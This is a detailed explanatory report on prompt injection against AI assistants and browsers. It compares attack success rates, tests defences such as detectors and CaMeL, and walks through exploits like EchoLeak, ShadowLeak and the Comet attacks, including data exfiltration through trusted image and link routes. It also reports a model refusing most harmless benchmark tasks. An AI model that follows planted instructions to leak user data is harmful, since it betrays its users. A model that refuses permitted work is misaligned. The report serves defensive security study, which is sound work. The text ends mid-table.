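Readers can safely compare only rows from the same test. The table can't show, for instance, whether Astra is safer than Opus 5, because 0.21% is a rate per query from one attacker and 2.0% is a rate within 15 attempts from another. Claude Opus 4.5 appears twice, with rates that differ by a factor of nine. The second rate comes from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which Anthropic used in its system card for that model. By the time of Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic relied partly on a new benchmark, which makes it harder to follow progress from one system card to the next.

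An attack's success can depend as much on the setting as on the model. VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat reported a rate of 7.03% per attempt in coding, again without safeguards. The two coding figures alone are not enough to tell whether the model had become more vulnerable or the test harder. Either way, an employer whose staff use an AI browser should ask for the success rate measured in a browser.

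How often attacks succeed also depends on the channel the text arrives through. *LivePI* (2026) found that email attacks succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model, while group chat attacks worked on every model. The researchers think this is partly due to how agents handle chat messages. The finding may matter to an office that connects its assistant to a team chat with outside guests.

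The scoring method can change the measured success rate by several points. *INFUSE* (2026) judged attacks in two ways and reported average success rates of 19.6% with a language model as judge and 15.4% with fixed rules.

### What happens when attackers try again

A rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring, but attackers rarely have to stop after one attempt. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p* and no try affects any other. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is:

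1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 200 times against Claude Opus 4.5, where 0.5% of attacks succeed, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 8.5% succeed, 27 tries give about a 91% chance (1 − 0.915²⁷).

Real tries aren't independent, and the formula can be badly wrong. Several tests report success rates for both one try and many, so the formula's predictions can be compared with what happened:

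| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Formula predicts | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, PIMiner on Arena scenarios | 28.6% | 10 | 97% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | Over 99.9% | 78.6% |

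The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In every row, the formula predicts a higher success rate than attackers achieved. The gap is widest, at about 54 percentage points, for PIMiner's ten tries. For Opus 4.5, it grows from under 5 points at ten tries to about 36 at 100. For Opus 4.6, the formula gives a 79% chance of success after eight tries, but attackers needed 200 to reach that rate.

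The main reason is probably that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If nine out of ten scenarios are impossible to attack and attacks on the tenth succeed half the time, the average success rate for one try is 5%. Ten tries will almost certainly break the weak scenario and none of the others, so the average rises only to 10%, not to the 40% given by the formula. Repeated tries therefore help an attacker only in the weak scenario, where a few are usually enough.

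Contestants can learn from failed attempts, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed. In the Arena, the number of successful attacks on several models rose sharply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, which may be when participants discovered effective strategies and began to reuse them. Over the whole contest, successes accumulated fairly steadily for every model, and participants didn't run out of attacks that worked, even against the most resistant models.

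Reflection reports similar results for Beam against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which had up to 200 attempts at each scenario. Individual prompt injection attempts rarely worked, but in most scenarios at least one did. Gray Swan trained Shade against Claude models, so an attacker trained against Beam might succeed more often.

Whether attempts are independent matters less to an attacker with many targets. If 200 firms each receive an attack with a 0.5% chance of working, the expected number of victims is 200 × 0.005 = 1, however closely the outcomes are linked. But linked outcomes change how the harm is spread. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks that had beaten a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked on the same model again. A message that has already worked once might therefore work at dozens of firms with the same assistant and a similar setup, while an untested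 one will most likely work at none. This makes simultaneous breaches at many firms more likely than the 0.5% average suggests.

The clerk's firm can also limit how many attempts a stranger gets. If it lets only email from known suppliers start her assistant, most strangers' messages won't trigger it.

### Capability and resistance

Dziemian and colleagues found only weak evidence that smarter models are harder to fool, so the problem may not shrink with each new release. They compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions. The correlation was −0.31, meaning that more capable models were slightly harder to attack. But with so few models, a correlation at least that strong would turn up about 30% of the time even if there were no relationship (*p* = 0.3). Taken at face value, it would explain only about a tenth of the variation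 between models.

Models with similar scores on capability tests can differ in how often attacks against them succeed. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. In Reflection's 2026 tests, Beam, DeepSeek V4 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Flash each completed 83.3% of the ordinary tasks on one test when nobody was attacking them, but the fixed attack succeeded 3.6% of the time against Beam, 2.3% against V4 Pro and 10.0% against V4 Flash.

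Within one company's range, more capable models tend to resist attacks better. Claude Opus 4.5 did better than Sonnet 4.5, which did better than Haiku 4.5, and *Agent Against Agent* describes the same tendency among OpenAI's models. This doesn't prove capability is the cause, since models from one company share much of their training, and a company may put more safety work into its flagship. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and how its developer trained it matter more than its ability.

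Reasoning before answering may make models somewhat more resistant to attacks. In the reruns, attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the version of Kimi K2 that reasons first and 35% against the version that doesn't. This evidence is inconclusive because it comes from one pair of models, and the contest had turned reasoning off for most of the others.

A low attack success rate can also mean that the assistant isn't capable enough to carry out the attacker's instructions. On the second test, Reflection's fixed attack succeeded against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra in only 4.6% of runs, but the model completed only 21.7% of the ordinary tasks. Reflection notes that the attack failed partly because the model didn't act at all. An assistant that can't work out how to forward an email can't forward one for an attacker, so making it more capable could remove this protection.

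Training can quickly change how often attacks succeed. On Reflection's first test, the fixed attack succeeded in 17.9% of runs against DeepSeek V4 Flash and in none against its successor, V4.1 Flash. The newer model also completed more of the ordinary tasks. An employer who approved or banned an assistant based on last year's figures may be judging a model that staff no longer use.

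## How well defences hold up in tests

Developers defend assistants against planted instructions in four main ways. They can train the model to ignore such instructions, screen what it reads with a detector, limit what it can do once an attack gets through, or have the user approve risky actions. Many of these defences do very well against a fixed list of known attacks, but they do much worse when the attacker can see what failed and try something else.

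*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so the companies that sell assistants presumably know about the problem.

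These are worst-case figures, because Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether anyone could break a defence at all. Some of the 12 defences were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to get forbidden answers from a model. A stranger who emails the clerk once has far fewer chances to adapt. Still, careful prompt wording, special training and detectors all failed in these tests, so a near-zero success rate for known attacks is little evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker.

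### Training the model

To train a model to resist prompt injection, a developer gives it examples in which a document contains instructions that differ from what the user asked for, then adjusts the model until it sticks to the user's request. Users wouldn't have to do anything differently.

The developers of MetaSecAlign, a model trained in this way, reported that fixed attacks from the public benchmark AgentDojo succeeded against it only 2% of the time. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate to 96% on the same benchmark. They compare this with earlier work on image recognition, where training gave real protection only if developers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned, and only against the kinds of attack they had used.

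Some developers change the prompt instead of training the model, for example by marking which text came from outside or by repeating the user's request after it. This takes few resources. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two such methods, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both.

Training probably does help, though, since some models resist the same adaptive attack much better than others. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,024 browsing tasks each, using pages that contained malicious instructions, most of which attackers had planted on real websites. The original instructions worked on 0.5% to 4% of tasks. The researchers then let an automated attacker rewrite them after each failure, with up to 64 attempts per task. It succeeded on 31% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65% against GPT-5.5, and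 79% to 95% against the other five.

The gap was even wider when the attacker wanted the agent to change something, such as a file or a setting, rather than give a false answer. The attacker succeeded on 8% of these tasks against Sonnet 5 and 91% against Kimi K2. None of the models had a separate detector in this comparison. Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of training, but training seems the most likely explanation for much of the difference.

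A model that resists attacks may also become suspicious of harmless work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in their version of AgentDojo. This count presumably includes runs with an extra defence, since the model completed 69% of the tasks without one. They suspect that the model recognised a well-known security test, in which case it might refuse less in an ordinary office. GPT-5.5 completed 87% of the same tasks, and none of 949 fixed attacks worked on it, so a model can resist such attacks and still be helpful.

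OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. These results are still consistent with that statement, despite the very low rate OpenAI later reported for GPT-6 Astra.

### Screening what the assistant reads

A detector is a separate program, usually a smaller model, that checks a page or email before the assistant reads it. If the detector finds a planted instruction, it can block the page. Detectors are easy to adopt because a firm can add one without changing the assistant.

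Detectors can fail by missing an attack or by raising a false alarm on a clean page. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI browser company Perplexity, measured both kinds of error with 38,675 pairs of web pages. Each pair consists of a page with a planted instruction and the same page without it, so a detector can't score well just by recognising topics that are common on attack pages. In 32,187 pairs, the instruction came from a live website that Perplexity's browsing agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the instruction's wording but rewrote the page around it to protect people's privacy.

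The researchers also converted every page into several formats, because assistants read web pages in different forms. HTML is the page's underlying code, Markdown is its text with simple formatting marks, and an accessibility tree is the outline of text and buttons that screen readers use. The researchers trained their own small detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs, then used the other 9,175 to compare it with general-purpose models that had only written instructions.

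Chen and colleagues report accuracy and false alarms, which can be used to calculate the share of attacks missed. Because half the test pages contain attacks, this share is twice the overall error rate minus the false alarm rate. For BrowseSafe-Guard on HTML, it is 2 × 1.70% − 1.35% = 2.05%.

| Detector | HTML: missed / false alarms | Markdown: missed / false alarms | Accessibility tree: missed / false alarms |
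|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 2.1% / 1.4% | 6.2% / 7.4% | 8.1% / 5.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.5% / 14.3% | 3.3% / 15.1% | 3.9% / 13.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.4% / 21.0% | 2.9% / 21.2% | 3.2% / 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.1% / 25.3% | 1.9% / 21.0% | 0.8% / 27.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 20% / 4.0% | about 23% / 3.8% | about 23% / 4.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.2% / 66.9% | 5.5% / 68.7% | 2.5% / 71.1% |
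| Llama 3.1 8B | about 89% / 1.4% | about 84% / 6.5% | about 86% / 4.7% |

Most of the general-purpose models catch nearly all the attacks only by raising many false alarms. Opus 5.5 raises few false alarms but misses a fifth or more of the attacks. The shares it missed are estimates because it left 4% to 5% of pages unclassified, mostly by refusing. BrowseSafe-Guard best balances catching attacks with avoiding false alarms, and it costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages, compared with $19 to $181 for the frontier models.

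Most models detect attacks less reliably in screenshots. A second version of BrowseSafe-Guard, trained on images, missed about 7% of attacks and raised false alarms on 6% of clean pages. The best of the four general-purpose models in this test, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, missed about 17% and raised false alarms on 28%. GPT-5.4 nano missed about three quarters of attacks.

Because most pages are harmless, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one page in 1,000 contains a planted instruction and a firm's assistants read 100,000 pages. BrowseSafe-Guard, reading HTML, would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks but block about 1,350 clean pages, so over 90% of its alarms would be false. Astra would block about 14,300 clean pages. If the clerk's assistant opened 50 clean pages a day, Astra would block about seven of them, and the clerk would probably soon want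 to turn it off.

Chen and colleagues don't break these errors down by language. Their pages cover dozens of languages, but about 89% of the planted instructions are in English. In 24.4% of the pairs, the instruction shares no language with its page, usually because the instruction is in English and the page is not. A detector could learn to treat that mismatch as a clue. It is unclear whether it would do as well with a Russian instruction on a Russian page.

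The wording of the attack also affects detection. Detectors missed more attacks in Markdown than in other formats, even though the Markdown still contained the full instruction. The share caught fell by about 4 percentage points for blunt commands to ignore previous instructions, and by 14 to 16 points for less obvious attacks, such as those that give the assistant a new role or tell it to prefer a certain product.

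The true rates of missed attacks are probably higher than the table suggests. Perplexity's classifier and a list of 25 text patterns selected the candidate pages. Three language models then voted twice each on whether a page contained an attack, and the researchers kept the page only if at least four of the six votes were yes. An attack that most of these models missed would therefore never have entered the benchmark. Perplexity also built the winning detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, and trained it on pages from the same collection, which gave it an advantage.

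A model that can spot an attack may still fall for it. Chen and colleagues had 15 models carry out tasks on the attack pages and, separately, classify the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it flagged that page as an attack in the other test. Opus 5.5 did both on 16% of pages, and Astra on 1.6%. These figures include partial steps towards the attacker's goal, such as adopting a tone that only the attacker asked for, so they aren't comparable with ordinary attack success rates. But they suggest that a separate check can be useful even when the assistant itself is good at recognising attacks.

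The researchers also put BrowseSafe-Guard in front of an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and let the automated attacker try to get past it:

| | No detector | With BrowseSafe-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Original attacks that worked | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Tasks attacked successfully within 8 tries | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Tasks attacked successfully within 64 tries | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Ordinary tasks completed, no attack | 97.9% | 91.2% |

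The detector cut the success rate of copied attacks by about two thirds, but a persistent attacker still usually succeeded. The detector also caused the agent to fail about one more ordinary task in 15. In nearly all the successful attacks, the rewritten page got past the detector. In 14 cases the detector blocked the page and the attack still succeeded, sometimes because the attacker's aim was to disrupt the task, which blocking the page did.

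Nasr and colleagues had similar results with four other detectors. Adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. The researchers still think detectors are worth having against unsophisticated attackers. That seems right for a firm that mostly receives copied attacks, but having a detector shouldn't be a reason to give the assistant access to the payroll system.

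### Fixing the plan before reading anything

Other defences assume that some attacks will fool the model, and they limit what those attacks can do. A simple one is to never give the same assistant private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced another, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It lets an assistant have all three but stops an outsider's text from adding new steps to the assistant's work.

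Suppose the clerk asks her assistant to find the supplier's latest email and send the new delivery date to the warehouse manager. With CaMeL, this happens as follows:

1. A planning model sees her request and a description of the available tools, but no email. It writes a short program that will find the message, extract the date and send the date to the manager.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It fetches the supplier's email and stores the text without showing it to the planning model.
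3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The software labels the date with where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the software checks the message, the recipient and the labels against the firm's policies. If they break a policy, it doesn't send the message.

If the supplier's email contains a hidden instruction to forward last year's quotes, only the second model reads it, and that model can't open the quotes or send email. The program has no step for forwarding them either. The attacker can still make the second model return the wrong date, so the manager might expect a lorry on the wrong day.

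The labels address attacks that change the data but not the plan. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a plan that finds Bob's email address in a team chat and sends him the time of a meeting. Someone who can post in the chat could plant a different address, and the program would send the message there while still following its plan. The label shows that the address came from an untrusted source, so a policy can block the message. But that policy would also block a message to Bob's real address if he had posted it in the chat himself.

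Plans and labels seem to protect against different attacks. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands ran CaMeL with its policies turned off, and one category of attack succeeded in 138 of 141 trials with the model MiMo-v2.5. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but the assistant became much less useful. An employer who wants the full protection therefore has to decide who may receive what, and accept that some legitimate work will break those rules.

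### What CaMeL costs

Estimates of how much defences reduce task performance vary widely. De Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues write in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) that the original tests on AgentDojo showed nearly all attacks being stopped, with comparable task performance. Other teams later got less favourable results.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with five models on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, in which a coordinating agent hands parts of the work to specialist agents. CaMeL lowered the task completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points. The drop was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, so the loss may shrink as models get better at planning. One of the researchers also worked on the original CaMeL, which makes this unfavourable result more credible.

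*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing defence, reports the worst figures for CaMeL. When its researchers ran CaMeL's published code on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. This probably underestimates how many tasks CaMeL can complete, because the researchers had to adapt its code to fit their test, and people rarely get the best out of a rival's software.

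Setup can affect how well CaMeL works, because its planning model has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing any of it. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL did reasonably well only after they had described the exact format of every tool's output. A firm would have to write these descriptions too, though only once for each tool.

Most of the remaining failures happened because the plan couldn't change. An ordinary assistant that learns that the delivery date is in an attachment can decide to open it. CaMeL can open it only if the original plan allowed for that step. CaMeL may also miss an obvious mistake. In some of the maintenance tasks, a specialist agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the coordinating agent's program continued with the wrong figures.

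CaMeL therefore suits predictable jobs better than requests like "deal with whatever the supplier needs". Garby, Gordon and Sands found an extreme case in which the user told the assistant to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction it found, and with the policies off, an attack succeeded twice. It's hard to see how any plan could have followed the file's instructions without letting the file's author direct the assistant.

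### Gaps in the design

On their version of AgentDojo, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL cut the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, even with no policies turned on. Most of that improvement came from older models. The rate fell from 36.1% to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and from 24.6% to 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL. These attacks were fixed, and CaMeL's advantage should be greater against an attacker who adapts, because a cleverly worded email still can't add a step to the plan. Nasr and colleagues didn't test this, as CaMeL wasn't among their 12 defences, although five of the researchers had helped to create it.

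The few attacks that still worked all used the same weakness, which appears when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated it with three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and a request to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both treated the instruction as data. But the coordinating agent then pasted the summary, which contained the instruction, into its message to the third agent, which handled notifications. That agent took the whole message as a request from its user, and its plan included emailing the applicants' details to an outsider.

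Their solution is to send the instruction and the data separately, as a parameterised query does for a database. The receiving agent plans from the instruction alone and gets the data only when its program runs. No attack succeeded with this change, but the share of maintenance tasks completed fell by another 3.2 percentage points on average. They acknowledge that CaMeL's software can lose track of some indirect links between untrusted data and later values, so a particular version may leak even if the design is sound.

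AI browsers are a harder case, because a plan for using a website has to allow for whatever might appear on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues adapted CaMeL to agents that use a screen. The adapted version used 1.88 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, so it would cost more to run. If the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie banners, an attacker can draw a fake banner to trigger that step. The researchers had two models check the page for fakes, which raised token use to 6.57 times the undefended level. The models struggled to catch fake banners without also rejecting real ones.

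Tests of defences also tend to cover only short attacks. Chen and colleagues reset the agent's environment before every attempt. Chu surveyed 116 papers on agent security and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, such as those that use an assistant's memory. Chu worked alone in classifying the papers, and the search ended in April 2026, so a newer or less visible benchmark may exist. Still, an employer who lets an assistant keep memories has little evidence about how well any defence works over time.

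### Asking the user

Human approval is meant to catch whatever gets past the other defences without limiting what the assistant can do, but it takes the user's time and attention. In Anthropic's experiment, few testers refused the dangerous command, and refusals became rarer during the session, which suggests that people start to approve out of habit.

A detector could make this worse if it asks the user about each suspicious page instead of blocking it. At Astra's false alarm rate, the clerk would get about seven unnecessary warnings for every 50 clean pages, and she would learn that the warnings are usually wrong.

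Approval also doesn't stop attacks that only change the assistant's answer, because there is no action to approve. For example, an attacker could get the assistant to recommend a fraudulent supplier, and a clerk might then place the order herself. In Chen and colleagues' adaptive tests, these attacks succeeded against every model more often than attacks that changed something beyond the answer. For GPT-5.5, the rates were 81% and 29%.

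The clerk also cannot rely on noticing afterwards that something went wrong. In the test with BrowseSafe-Guard, 194 attacks made the agent change something, and in 182 of them the agent also completed the user's task. If the clerk got the draft reply she had asked for, she would have little reason to check what else the assistant had done.

Asking for approval less often and at a better time may help. Anthropic's users rejected whole plans far more often than single actions. CaMeL writes its whole plan before it reads any outside text, so a firm could show the clerk that plan in plain language and ask her to approve it once. An attacker couldn't have influenced the plan at that point, so she would mainly be checking that the assistant had understood her.

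For the riskiest actions, a firm can also require a second approval and have software confirm that no plan leaves it out. Nikolaou and colleagues built a checker for CaMeL that examines every path through a plan before it runs. In one of their examples, nobody may disconnect a computer from the network without the incident response team's approval. If the checker finds a path that breaks this rule, it describes the problem to the planning model, which can add the missing step. The checker simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans. It also can't ensure that the approver reads the request carefully.

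## Security flaws shown in commercial products

Tests of models and detectors leave out much of a finished product, such as the maker's filters, the page that displays its answers and the other services it can reach. Researchers have also attacked finished products, and in 2025 and 2026 they found ways to extract private data from assistants made by Microsoft, OpenAI, Perplexity and xAI. The best documented case is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software.

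### EchoLeak

Suppose the clerk's firm used Microsoft 365 in early 2025, and a stranger sent her a long email that looked like a guide to office procedures. She never opened it. Later she asked Copilot a question about her work, and Copilot searched her mail, files and chats. It found the stranger's email and some of the firm's documents, and passed them all to the model. Details from those documents went to the stranger while her browser was displaying the answer.

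Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains how Aim Labs, the research group of a company called Aim Security, made such an attack work. Six boundaries failed:

1. Microsoft's filter for planted instructions let the email through. Aim Labs had written the instructions as if they were for the human recipient, and the email never mentioned an AI.
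2. Copilot's search accepted a stranger's email as a source for a question about internal business. The email covered many everyday topics, so it could match many different questions.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out the most sensitive information in its input, which came from inside the firm.
4. Copilot was supposed to remove links to outside sites from its answers, but its filter missed some ways of writing them. The same gap let through images, which browsers load without a click.
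5. The page that shows Copilot's answers could load images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request. The browser therefore contacted Microsoft, and Microsoft contacted the attacker's server, with the stolen details in the address.
6. Copilot normally names its sources, but the email told it not to mention this one, so the user had no clue that an outsider was involved.

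Ravia calls this a "zero-click" attack because the victim doesn't have to open the email or click on anything, but she does have to ask Copilot something that leads it to the email. The attacker could get only what was in the model's input at that moment, such as the conversation so far and the documents Copilot had fetched, so one question wouldn't have exposed her whole mailbox.

Ravia describes EchoLeak as the first practical attack of its kind. Willison (2025) called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and another case of the lethal trifecta. Rehberger's 2023 theft of email through ChatGPT was similar, but the user had to send ChatGPT to the malicious page. With EchoLeak, Copilot retrieved the malicious text without the user directing it there, which makes the attack much easier to carry out against someone doing ordinary work.

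### What Microsoft changed

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft made the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips outside content of embedded images and the style of link that Aim Labs used. Microsoft also reportedly added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some contexts. Reddy and Gujral worked from public material and didn't reproduce the attack, so they may have missed other changes. Neither reported change helps the model distinguish the clerk's request from a stranger's text. Blocking outside messages would also make Copilot less useful to her, since much of her work involves asking about suppliers' emails.

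It isn't clear whether a cautious employer could have prevented the attack before Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ravia says that, to the best of Aim Labs' knowledge, no administrator setting would have helped. Aim Labs' Q&A page, *EchoLeak*, says Copilot's default configuration was at fault and that firms can set Copilot to ignore outside email. Both could be true if Microsoft added that setting while fixing the flaw, as Reddy and Gujral's account suggests.

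EchoLeak is CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high) (GCVE, 2025). Both used the same scoring system and agreed that an attacker could exploit the flaw remotely and with little difficulty, without an account or the victim's help. They also agreed that the loss of confidentiality would be high.

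They disagreed on two points. Microsoft judged that an attacker could reach beyond the faulty component into something under separate control, and could alter data slightly as well as read it. The database's staff judged that neither was true. The scoring system adds a figure for ease of attack to one for impact, and multiplies the sum by 1.08 if the attack reaches beyond the component:

Microsoft: 1.08 × (3.9 + 4.7) ≈ 9.3

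US database: 3.9 + 3.6 = 7.5

The first point accounts for most of the gap, because changing it alone would raise the database's score to 8.6. It depends on whether the clerk's mail and files are part of Copilot or something separate that Copilot can open. That kind of question is usually easier to answer for ordinary software.

Neither score measures how likely an attack is. The same entry includes an automated forecast, which in November 2026 put the chance of EchoLeak being exploited in the following 30 days at about 7%. Microsoft had fixed the flaw about 18 months earlier, so that figure is of little use to customers.

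According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that the flaw had affected no customers. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also recorded exploitation as "none" three days after Aim Labs publicly disclosed the flaw. Microsoft's statement carries some weight because the company runs the service and could search its own records for the attack, but Ravia doesn't explain how Microsoft checked.

### More routes through Copilot

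A year later, researchers at the data security company Varonis found another way to steal data through Copilot, which they called SearchLeak. *Критический баг в Copilot позволял похищать коды двухфакторной аутентификации* (2026), an article in the Russian security magazine Хакер, describes the attack. The victim clicked a link to a genuine Microsoft address that contained a search request. Copilot searched her mail and put what it found into the address of an image. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned Copilot's answers into plain text, but it took effect only after the browser had tried to load the image. The browser's request went through Bing, which Microsoft had approved as a safe destination, and Bing passed it on to the attacker.

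Varonis used SearchLeak to steal one-time login codes from email, so an attacker who could read a mailbox might have been able to enter other accounts too. Microsoft fixed the flaw about a week before Varonis published the details, according to a report reposted on SoylentNews. Both EchoLeak and SearchLeak sent data out through a service that Microsoft trusted because it was Microsoft's own.

In December 2026, Aim Labs, now called Cato AI Labs, described three more zero-click attacks on Copilot that began with an email, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026). The attacks sent data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code that Copilot ran. According to Microsoft's documentation, this code couldn't contact the outside world, but in the researchers' attack it did. Microsoft fixed the three routes between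 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knew of no real attacks that had used them.

These reports suggest that Microsoft can close each route but can't easily find them all before others do. Researchers have good reason to study Copilot because many businesses use it and it can open a lot of valuable data, so the reports don't show that it is less secure than its rivals.

### Data that leaves from the provider's servers

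Radware's *ShadowLeak* demonstrated a flaw in Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. In the demonstration, a user had connected Gmail and asked for research on that day's email. One message contained instructions in text that the user couldn't see. With no visible sign to the user, Deep Research followed them, found an employee's name and address in another email, and opened a URL that included both.

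With EchoLeak, the victim's browser made the first request, so a firm that monitors its browsers or network would have had some chance of noticing, although the request went to a Microsoft address and would have looked fairly normal. With ShadowLeak, OpenAI's servers made the request and the stolen data left without passing through the firm's computers, so the firm's usual monitoring had nothing to inspect. Radware adds that ChatGPT would load images only from a limited set of trusted addresses, but the researchers found no comparable limit on the pages Deep Research could open.

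An employer in this position depends on the provider to block the request or record it. OpenAI's later Lockdown Mode limits requests on the provider's side, where the employer cannot limit them.

Radware reports that its finished attack succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't give the number of tests. The first attempts failed because the agent recognised the request as malicious and refused, and later ones worked only some of the time. The researchers improved the attack by reading parts of the agent's reasoning, which ChatGPT displayed at the time. Their experience fits the laboratory results on adaptive attackers.

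The researchers argue that the same method would work through calendar invitations, shared files and team chats, since Deep Research could read those too. This is plausible, but they demonstrated it only with Gmail. They reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them, and acknowledged it on 3 September.

### AI browsers

An ordinary browser keeps websites apart, so a page an employee visits can't read her webmail in another tab. An AI browser's assistant can open both the page and the webmail. Michael Bargury, whose company Zenity sells security for AI agents, told Forkast that such browsers are "trading away decades of hard-won security engineering for convenience".

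In 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that Perplexity's Comet could be a confused deputy, like the compiler at Tymshare. Its researchers hid instructions behind a spoiler tag in a Reddit comment. According to SlashGear's *AI Browsers Face A New Kind Of Attack*, when a user asked Comet to summarise the page, the assistant went to the user's email and sent messages from it to an outsider.

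Brave later reported similar weaknesses in Comet, in another AI browser called Fellou, and possibly in others. It warned that malicious sites could reach users' bank, email and work accounts, according to Search Engine Journal's *Brave Reveals Systemic Security Issues In AI Browsers*. Other researchers have continued to find such attacks. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers* (2026) describes a July 2026 attack in which a page framed the assistant's task as a game, so the assistant treated risky actions as fictional.

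At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Zenity showed that the weakness was widespread. It made five products act against their users with ordinary content such as an email, a calendar invitation or a link under a social media post. Notebookcheck's *Claude, Gemini, Comet* lists the products as Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Comet, ChatGPT Atlas and Copilot in Edge. Claude Opus 5's perfect record in Anthropic's browser tests is consistent with this result, because Anthropic measured how often a particular set of attacks worked, while Zenity needed only one successful attack against each product.

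### An ordinary software flaw in the same products

A month later, the company Forever Security published research on a different kind of flaw in browser assistants, including four of the same products. The research showed that a single browser extension, a small add-on such as an ad blocker, could take over AI features in Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains the design the five products share. One part of the assistant runs in the browser, where it can see the screen, open files or click on things. The model runs on the company's servers and sends that part instructions through one trusted web page. Extensions aren't supposed to command the assistant, but many have permission to change web pages. Forever Security's extension changed the trusted page and used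 it to send commands as if they came from the company.

What an attacker could do then depended on how much power each company had given its assistant:

| Product | What the extension could use or read | Public record and score | Reward paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Live in Chrome | Local files, camera and microphone, browser profile, screenshots | CVE-2026-0628, 8.8 | $7,000 |
| Comet | The AI agent, local files, browser profile, browsing history, screenshots | None | $7,000 |
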